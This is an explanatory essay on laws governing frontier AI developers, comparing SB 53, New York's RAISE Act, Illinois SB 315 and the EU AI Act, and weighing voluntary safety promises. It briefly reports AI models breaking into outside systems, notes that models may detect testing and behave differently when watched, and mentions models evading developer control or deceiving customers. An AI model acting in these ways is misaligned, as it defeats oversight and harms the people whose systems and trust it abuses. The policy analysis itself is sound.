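# How the law can make companies that develop advanced AI behave responsibly

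## What does it mean to regulate the conduct of AI companies?

Regulating the conduct of AI companies means placing legal duties on the firms that build the most capable AI models. These duties cover how a company trains, tests and releases a model, uses it in-house, and protects it from theft. Many other AI rules apply only when someone uses AI in a particular setting, such as policing or critical infrastructure. Since 2024, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind the developers themselves.

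Few companies develop advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives examples of leading models from eight companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China.

### From training to release

A model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a company runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well. The company then makes the model useful by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). The finished weights are a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, which shaped much of the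 later debate, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out that many more people can afford to misuse a model than to build one, because training costs far more than running.

Well before it sells anything, a company makes choices that can endanger outsiders. When it decides to train a bigger model, it does not know exactly what the model will be able to do. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, but Anderljung and colleagues collected cases in which a particular skill (modular arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi) seemed to appear suddenly, though they noted that other researchers dispute this reading. Even without sudden jumps, nobody can test a general-purpose model for everything it might be able to do, so the company also decides how thoroughly to test. Models can often detect that they are being tested, and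 Bommasani and colleagues warned that the results might therefore understate the harm a model could do once released.

A company's own staff may use a model for months before any customer sees it, and a law that applied only at release would not cover anything that went wrong in that time. Someone could also steal the weights before release, because they exist as soon as training ends. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

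A company that releases a model as an online service can monitor how people use it, add safeguards and withdraw it, while a company that publishes the model's weights gives up most of that control. In both cases, the model's abilities can grow after release as users find better ways to prompt it, connect it to other software or fine-tune it. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation has to cover every stage, from development to the modifications people make after release.

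### Whom the American laws cover, and which risks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines the main terms used to regulate AI companies, and New York and Illinois copied those definitions almost word for word.

It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many operations, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

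A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, so some duties can apply before the model is finished. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers have heavier duties, though people disagree about whether computing power and revenue identify the right companies.

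*Catastrophic risk* has the longest definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
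- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a great deal. A chatbot that harmed thousands of users one at a time would not qualify, because no single incident would reach the threshold. On a plain reading, a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directed the model would not qualify either, because the second item covers only conduct without meaningful oversight. The definition also excludes information the public can already get elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

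### Duties, standards of care, penalties and liability

A law can require a company to assess its model's dangers, mitigate them, disclose what it found and did, report to an authority when something goes wrong, and submit to checks by outsiders. SB 53 addresses all five, some much more strongly than others.

The disclosure requirements are the strongest. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework, which is its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and their results. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report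 a critical safety incident, such as death or injury after a model escapes control, to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe its approach to using third parties for outside checks, but does not require the company to hire any. The company must also describe how it applies safeguards against catastrophic risk, and then do what it described. Because the law does not require the company to bring that risk below any particular level, the law's effect depends heavily on what the company puts in its own plan.

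A duty is something a company must do, and a *standard of care* sets how well the company must do it. In American negligence law, the usual standard is the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. In SB 53, the phrase "due care" appears only in the opening findings, where the California Legislature wrote that collective safety will depend partly on it, and no operative section makes it a requirement.

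An example shows the difference between a penalty and liability. Suppose a company's framework commits it to an outside test of every new model for help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date. California's Attorney General can sue the company for breaching its duty to follow its own framework, and a court can order a *civil penalty* of up to $1 million, payable to the state, even if nobody came to harm. Now suppose that someone uses the model to hurt people. *Liability* concerns whether the company owes the victims compensation. They would have to sue under the ordinary law of negligence or defective products and show, among other things, that the company's conduct or product caused their injuries. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right of action, so a victim cannot sue for a breach of the statute itself. All three state laws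 leave existing remedies unchanged.

A law can also impose a duty without a penalty. In all three states, every frontier developer must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to do so apply only to *large* frontier developers. If a company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue hid an incident, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek a civil penalty for it under these acts.

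### How the laws came about

When Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal in 2023, they did not think that the models then in use had the dangerous capabilities they were worried about. Their case rested on where the technology was heading. The 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They proposed three building blocks:

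- a process for setting safety standards, in which experts from different sectors take part;
- registration and reporting requirements, so that regulators can see what companies are developing;
- mechanisms to make companies comply, which might be sanctions from a supervisory authority or a licence to deploy (and possibly even to develop) a frontier model.

They also suggested training compute as a first way to identify these models, and mentioned a figure of 10^26 operations. They admitted that their definition was not yet precise enough for a regulation.

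California's first attempt was SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models that took 10^26 operations to train and cost at least $100 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the Attorney General and be able to shut their models down, and the Attorney General could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models and put duties on companies that supply computing power. OpenAI was among its opponents.

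Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". The bill's requirements also did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "severe consequences for bad actors".

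Newsom had by then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead the study that became the California Report of June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. Its motto was "trust but verify", and it recommended more public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful events. It drew partly on the history of tobacco companies, which had suppressed independent research, and oil companies, which had misrepresented what they knew about climate change while lawmakers were deciding what to do. It said it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. The report also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. In May 2025, for instance, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

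Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. Its findings cite the report, and it took up disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but left third-party evaluation optional. The new law kept the old bill's 10^26 threshold, although the veto message had complained about regulating by size. It partly answers that complaint by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year. The larger change is that it drops the old bill's board, shutdown requirement and special liability. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as the law firm Cooley noted in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

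Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, having already agreed on changes with lawmakers. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which she signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the December text and replaced it with rules similar to those in SB 53. Summaries from before that date therefore describe rules that will never apply. The amending act also has some features of its own, including a 72-hour deadline for companies to report an incident and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules.

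Illinois went furthest of the three. Its SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's record of *IL SB0315*, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It is the first state law to require an independent audit of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for audits and safety frameworks start a year later. The clauses on transparency reports and incident reports set no later date, so throughout 2027 Illinois will require summaries of assessments made under safety frameworks that it does not yet require companies to have. This should matter little, because California and New York will both require such a framework.

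The three states have mostly built the second block of the 2023 proposal. New York and Illinois even have a form of registration, under which a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its names, offices, owners and contacts. This falls well short of a licence, since neither statute lets officials refuse the filing because a model is unsafe. Companies still largely set their own safety standards.

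The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further on this point. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, but one chapter covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model is presumed to fall into this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to assess systemic risks and to mitigate them regardless of what the company has promised. Providers may follow a Code of Practice to show that they comply, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them.

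The four regimes compare as follows in December 2026.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties for large ones | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
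| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | Attorney General; office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones; $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; yearly disclosure statement; yearly independent audit | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | As in New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
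| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Model evaluation; assessment and mitigation of systemic risk; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

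## Why not rely on companies' own promises?

Supporters of a law usually argue, on economic grounds, that even well-meaning companies will take more risk than is good for everyone else. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had all published safety frameworks before California required them to. Their executives often talk about the dangers of AI, and presumably none of them wants to cause a catastrophe. But supporters of a law also point to what has happened to the promises these companies have made.

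### Why a careful company might still cut its testing

A developer that releases a dangerous model may lose customers, spend money on repairs and pay compensation. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had never dealt with the company, such as the victims of an engineered disease. Economists call such a cost an *externality*. When a company decides how long to test, it weighs the cost of more testing against only its own expected losses, so it stops sooner than it would if it had to bear everyone's losses.

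Competition adds to the problem. Testing takes time, and a rival that tests less can launch first and win the customers. Even managers who care about people outside the company may conclude that waiting would only lose customers to a less careful rival.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. Companies A and B compete for a market worth $10 billion in profit. If they launch together, they split it evenly. If only one of them cuts its testing, that company launches first and takes $8 billion, which leaves $2 billion for the other. Cutting also brings a 10% chance of a serious accident that would cost the company $10 billion, or $1 billion on average. Full testing removes that risk. The expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

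| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests fully** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: 2, B: 7 |
| **A cuts testing** | A: 7, B: 2 | A: 4, B: 4 |

If B tests fully, A earns $7 billion by cutting back on testing and $5 billion by testing fully. If B cuts back, A earns $4 billion by cutting back too and $2 billion by testing fully. A earns more by cutting back in either case, and so does B. So both cut back, and each earns $4 billion instead of the $5 billion it would have earned if both had tested fully. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two could promise each other to test fully, but each would then gain by breaking the promise.

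Suppose each accident would also do $40 billion of damage to people outside the companies, so that each company that cuts its testing causes them an expected loss of $4 billion. When both companies cut, they expect to earn $8 billion between them, while outsiders expect to lose $8 billion. If each company had to pay for all the harm it caused, its expected loss from cutting would rise from $1 billion to $5 billion, and full testing would be more profitable whatever its rival did. A penalty would have the same effect if a company that cut its testing expected to pay more than $2 billion.

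The result depends on the numbers. If launching first brought a company only an extra $500 million, the $1 billion expected cost of an accident would keep both companies testing. Anyone who thinks self-regulation can work therefore has to believe that being first is worth fairly little, or that an accident would cost the company a lot. Real companies also compete over one release after another, so each might keep testing as long as it saw the other doing so. But a lot of testing happens out of sight, which makes it hard for each company to know whether the other is still testing.

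### What happened to earlier promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have people attack their models to find weaknesses, to protect model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

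*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored the 16 companies on evidence they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

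A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, not that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. But the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, so the public could not find out which ones companies were keeping. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, because a company can promise to do what it already does.

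At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. This promise is easier to check, and many companies kept it. Two signatories, Mistral of France and Z.ai of China (called Zhipu when it signed), still had no framework in the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For this edition of the index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades call for some caution because the experts relied mostly on public information, could not verify what companies told them, and each decided how much weight to give each item. Some items also measure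 a company's opinions more than its practices, such as whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025.

The experts' finding about promises to pause matters more here, and anyone can check it against the documents. Earlier frameworks had committed some companies to stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous for their safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, four companies have since weakened or dropped such promises:

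- Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind in effect cancelled the pause commitments in its earlier versions.
- Meta also retreated from its commitments to pause.

Some of these companies explain that their rivals might not stop, which is company A's reasoning in the example. This has some force, because a careful company that stops alone loses its lead while less careful ones carry on. But if each company promises to be cautious only if the others are, none of them has promised to go first. The companies' more recent statements have the same problem. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said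 he would support a pause. Their support depended on other well-resourced companies, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. Nobody defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide that it could end.

A company can also retreat in smaller steps that few people notice. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much companies disclose when they revise their safety frameworks. Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one, along with each company's own account of its revisions, such as a changelog or blog post. Seven of the developers had issued more than one version, and Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, covering 710 commitments. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly the company committed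 itself, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result.

For eight of the twelve pairs, the company had published some account of the revision. The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published none. Those eight revisions contained 392 material changes. For each change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. In 118 cases, or 30%, the account did not mention the change even in general terms. In another 134 cases, it mentioned the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, without making clear what had happened to it. Zhu counts both groups as silent, which gives the headline figure of 64%.

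One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerned models that could speed up AI research. It originally referred to a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. A later version dropped the number and replaced the dates with "historical rates", though the company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under the broader definition of silence, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that were new in the later versions. If those are included, weakenings make up slightly under half of all changes, so companies were adding promises while loosening existing ones.

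These numbers are less reliable than they look. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out all the checks on it, although Anthropic was one of the companies under study. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no second person coded the documents independently. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, so the finding about the direction of changes is more reliable than the exact rates at which they went unannounced. Counting changes also gives a small edit in wording the same weight as the removal of a promise to pause. Zhu does not infer that anyone hid changes, since the people who write changelogs may simply prefer to describe what is new.

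Anthropic's weakening of its pause commitment shows that a company can be open about a large change and still leave out many others. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for most revisions of its framework, but not for version 3.0, its largest revision and the one that weakened the pause commitment. It did explain at length why it was loosening promises that had bound it regardless of what its rivals did. But Zhu found 27 material changes, out of 86, that the explanation did not mention, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards.

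The pro-regulation advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation charges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that over two years each of the three leading developers "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" with no external standard to stop it. The brief gives no examples and does not discuss the companies' reasons, so it adds little evidence. The changes to the pause commitments support the claim that companies walked back their promises. They do not show that anyone became less safe, because a company can loosen a promise without changing its behavior, and some of the early promises may have been badly designed.

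### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", the companies' latest joint promise (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord followed a run of incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems.

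Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the one-page text as deliberately light-touch. It has four layers. Each company is to set up internal controls, including controls to stop its models from hacking into systems. An internal team is to make those controls work and fix problems. An independent outside body is to assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board is to make sure the company fixes any problems the assessors find. According to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), a summary on China National Radio's website, companies are also to monitor their models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to meet regularly to work out common standards.

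Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea for the accord at a state dinner for China's president and then drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The article adds that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) also traces the idea to the dinner, citing one unnamed source. If these reports are right, the head of one of the companies wrote the rules that his company would follow.

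Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. But the published accounts describe no deadline, no standard for the outside assessors to apply and no duty to publish their findings. A company could hire an assessor, receive a damning report and change nothing without breaking any term that reporters described.

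The accord also says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Rugaber and colleagues pointed out that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps, or had promised them before. This will make it hard to tell what the accord changes, as it was with the 2023 commitments.

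Outsiders cannot check whether a company is keeping a promise if they cannot read its terms. In August 2026, the White House and several companies reviewed a draft framework for vetting the companies' models before release. Participation was to be voluntary, and the White House had no plans to publish the terms, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune.

### What restrains a company without a new law

Companies have their own reasons to be careful. A business that lets an AI model into its computer systems wants to know that the model will not damage them, and it can buy from another developer. An insurer can charge a reckless developer more or refuse to cover it. Investors worry too. Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in its prospectus for selling shares to the public, according to Duball. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own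 share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. Employees can object, resign or go to the press, and the leading companies compete hard for skilled researchers.

In the terms of the example, these pressures raise the amount that an accident would cost the company itself, but it is uncertain by how much. Customers mostly care about harm to themselves. Insurers care about the claims they might have to pay, which depend on the company's legal liability. Companies can ignore their employees' concerns. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to company emails that the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing.

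But companies sometimes give up money for safety. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract in early 2026 because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues reported. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said the next day.

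The best recent evidence for self-regulation is that OpenAI held back a new product because of safety concerns, apparently without any official ordering it to. A sceptic could answer that OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. It was facing a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in and bad publicity about its security, and it was planning to sell shares. It was also already regulated, because California's law was in force by then and required it to follow its own safety framework. And one case cannot show how often companies release models despite similar concerns, since outsiders rarely hear about those decisions.

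Voluntary practice is also faster. Illinois's required audits do not start until 2028, while a company that signed the White House accord could hire an assessor at once. Wang and colleagues noted that companies can also try different methods and use the same ones in every country. The safety framework began as a voluntary document, and legislators later made it compulsory.

Making safety frameworks compulsory has not stopped companies from weakening them. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Zhu compared revisions from before and after the law took effect and found that, on the broader definition, companies were silent about 60% of material changes before and 67% after. The sample of three revisions before and five after is too small to show that the law failed, but there is no sign yet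 that it has made companies more open. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, so that readers can check the list against the text.

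## Which companies should the duties cover?

Legislators who want to make companies publish safety frameworks must first decide which companies to cover. They can attach the duties to models, so that anyone who builds a sufficiently powerful one has to comply. They can attach them to uses, such as hiring or lending, so that the duties fall on whoever applies AI to those tasks. Or they can attach them to companies of a certain size or kind, whatever those companies build.

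American drug law mostly regulates individual products, while much of banking and insurance law regulates whole companies. This is because financial products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that frontier AI is more like banking.

### Rules about uses

A rule about uses can deal with harms that don't depend on a model's power. Even a simple program can discriminate against job applicants, and a law about frontier models would not apply to it. But a rule about uses comes too late for some of the dangers that frontier models might pose. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its customers, who might be the ones it deceives, will probably not notice and could not fix it if they did.

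Rules about uses can also burden far more people. Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans, medical care and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the text could have covered an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, since an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court might have read the bill more narrowly, but the employer could not have been sure of that in advance.

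### Rules about models

Legislators have used training compute as a stand-in for how dangerous a model is, with a threshold of 10^26 operations in the three American states and 10^25 in the EU. They could instead name the dangerous abilities in the law, but a company that found such an ability in its model would then bring itself under the law, which would give it a reason not to look.

Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on the question soon after Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal, saw several advantages in using training compute to decide which companies are covered. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable than others of the same type. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and because it is expensive, a threshold automatically exempts small developers. One method in the EU's guidelines calculates compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time they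 run, their top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on models trained in legal work, uses this method. Its count includes 32 extra chips that ran another model to grade answers during each stage of reinforcement learning.

The link between training compute and ability has since weakened. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It did better when it could use more computing power on each question. That computing is part of *inference*, the running of a finished model, and doesn't count as training. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

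SB 53 deals with part of this problem by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. This will matter more if reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of training, as many observers expected when Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote. But if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more ability than one used for ordinary training, a model can still become dangerous before it reaches the threshold. SB 53 does not count inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing regimes and found none that attaches a duty to it.

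Companies near the threshold will also have to decide which operations to count. Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^25 operations for the original training run, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to have an older model write practice problems for the new one. The company is a frontier developer if the practice problems count, because they raise its total from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26. SB 53 does not specify which total is right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on what companies report, so officials cannot easily check a company's figures.

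A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. The same paper estimates that training compute for the largest models doubles roughly every six months, a sixteenfold increase in two years. If this continues, many models well behind the frontier will soon exceed 10^26 operations. Toner and Fist distinguished models that push the limits of what AI can do from models above some fixed level of risk. The California Legislature's findings said it wanted to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it, but a fixed threshold will do this less well every year.

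The EU's threshold is more flexible, because the European Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations if it has "high impact capabilities". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, still expected the compute threshold to matter a great deal in practice, because the AI Office has too few people to examine every model.

### The case for regulating the company

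Ball and Ramakrishnan would make characteristics of the company, such as its spending, the main test of who has to comply. Their argument has four premises:

- Training compute is becoming a worse guide to danger, and nobody has found a better property of models to use.
- Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would meet a compute threshold.
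- The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do, and legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than its training methods.
- A high spending threshold spares small companies and lets officials concentrate on the few that matter most, which they put at five to ten in the United States.

Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. They offer this as an example and say legislators could choose another sum, count only spending on computing power, or combine several tests.

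Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest a way to avoid defining a "new" model. SB 53 requires transparency reports for new or "substantially modified" models, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Under their proposal, a company could instead report at regular intervals on major new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and whenever it makes a major decision that is likely to increase them.

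The argument that some dangers do not come from a single model is persuasive, but it supports company-wide duties more than a spending threshold. Legislators can use a model to identify the company and then regulate everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and call it a sensible intermediate step. The three states partly do this already, since a single frontier model brings a company under the law and a large developer's framework must cover internal governance as well as testing. But SB 53 requires the framework to cover security only for unreleased model weights, so a company could leave out how it protects its training methods. The framework also has to cover only frontier models, which leaves out the hundreds of small ones.

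### Objections to a test based on size

A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that such a threshold will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, and they write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate those below it. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, so they put more weight on making critical infrastructure harder to attack. The California Legislature similarly found that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be necessary.

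According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the act's original 2025 text also covered models made by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a frontier model or its output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The legislature dropped that clause when it adopted California's definitions.

A large company might also try to get under a threshold by splitting itself up. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to disregard such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. The state laws add together the revenue of all companies under common control, so moving a laboratory into a subsidiary would not reduce the total. A start-up that depends on a technology giant for money and chips would still count as separate if the giant does not control it. The affiliate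 rule also applies only to revenue, so if two sister companies each did half of a training run, California would have to argue about whose computing it was. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, by contrast, defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert.

A spending test also has a loophole. The sample definition covers work aimed at abilities comparable to typical human cognition, so a company could argue that much of its research budget has a less ambitious aim.

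Open-weight releases are hard for any of these approaches to handle. People who remove a published model's safeguards may operate on too small a scale, or be too hard to find, for a law about large companies to affect them, so the original developer's duties have to apply mostly before release. This is a reason to cover open-weight developers at a lower level of spending or compute than companies that keep control of their models, though none of the three states does so.

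The opposite worry is that rules based on size will cover companies that do little risky work. Even a very large supermarket chain is not a frontier developer if it only buys AI from others. But if it trained one modest shopping assistant using more than 10^26 operations, it would have the same duties as a leading laboratory. Its framework could be short, though, because the state laws let companies describe their own approach.

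### Four hypothetical developers

The table applies the tests to four invented companies. It assumes that each one's model is available in the places concerned.

| Developer | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act | Spending over $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rich laboratory: model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations; revenue $20 billion; AI research $10 billion | Large frontier developer, with all duties | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Covered |
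| Start-up: 2 × 10^26 operations; revenue $100 million; AI research $700 million | Frontier developer, with lighter duties | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered |
| Foreign open-weight developer: 5 × 10^25 operations; revenue $2 billion; AI research $400 million | Not covered | Presumed to pose systemic risk | Not covered |
| Fine-tuner: adds 10^24 operations to another company's model of 2 × 10^26; revenue $3 billion; AI research $50 million | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |

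The start-up shows why revenue is a weak test. It depends on investors' money, but its model may be as capable as the laboratory's. Under SB 53 it must report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and publish a basic transparency report, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise any risk assessment. If it breaks the duties it does have, it faces no civil penalty under the act, because it is not a *large* frontier developer. Even if its sales passed $500 million in 2027, it would not become one until 2028.

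The foreign developer falls between the American and European thresholds. If it trained its next model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it would meet the states' definition of a large frontier developer, which has no exception for foreign developers or open weights. However, the states might struggle to enforce the duties abroad.

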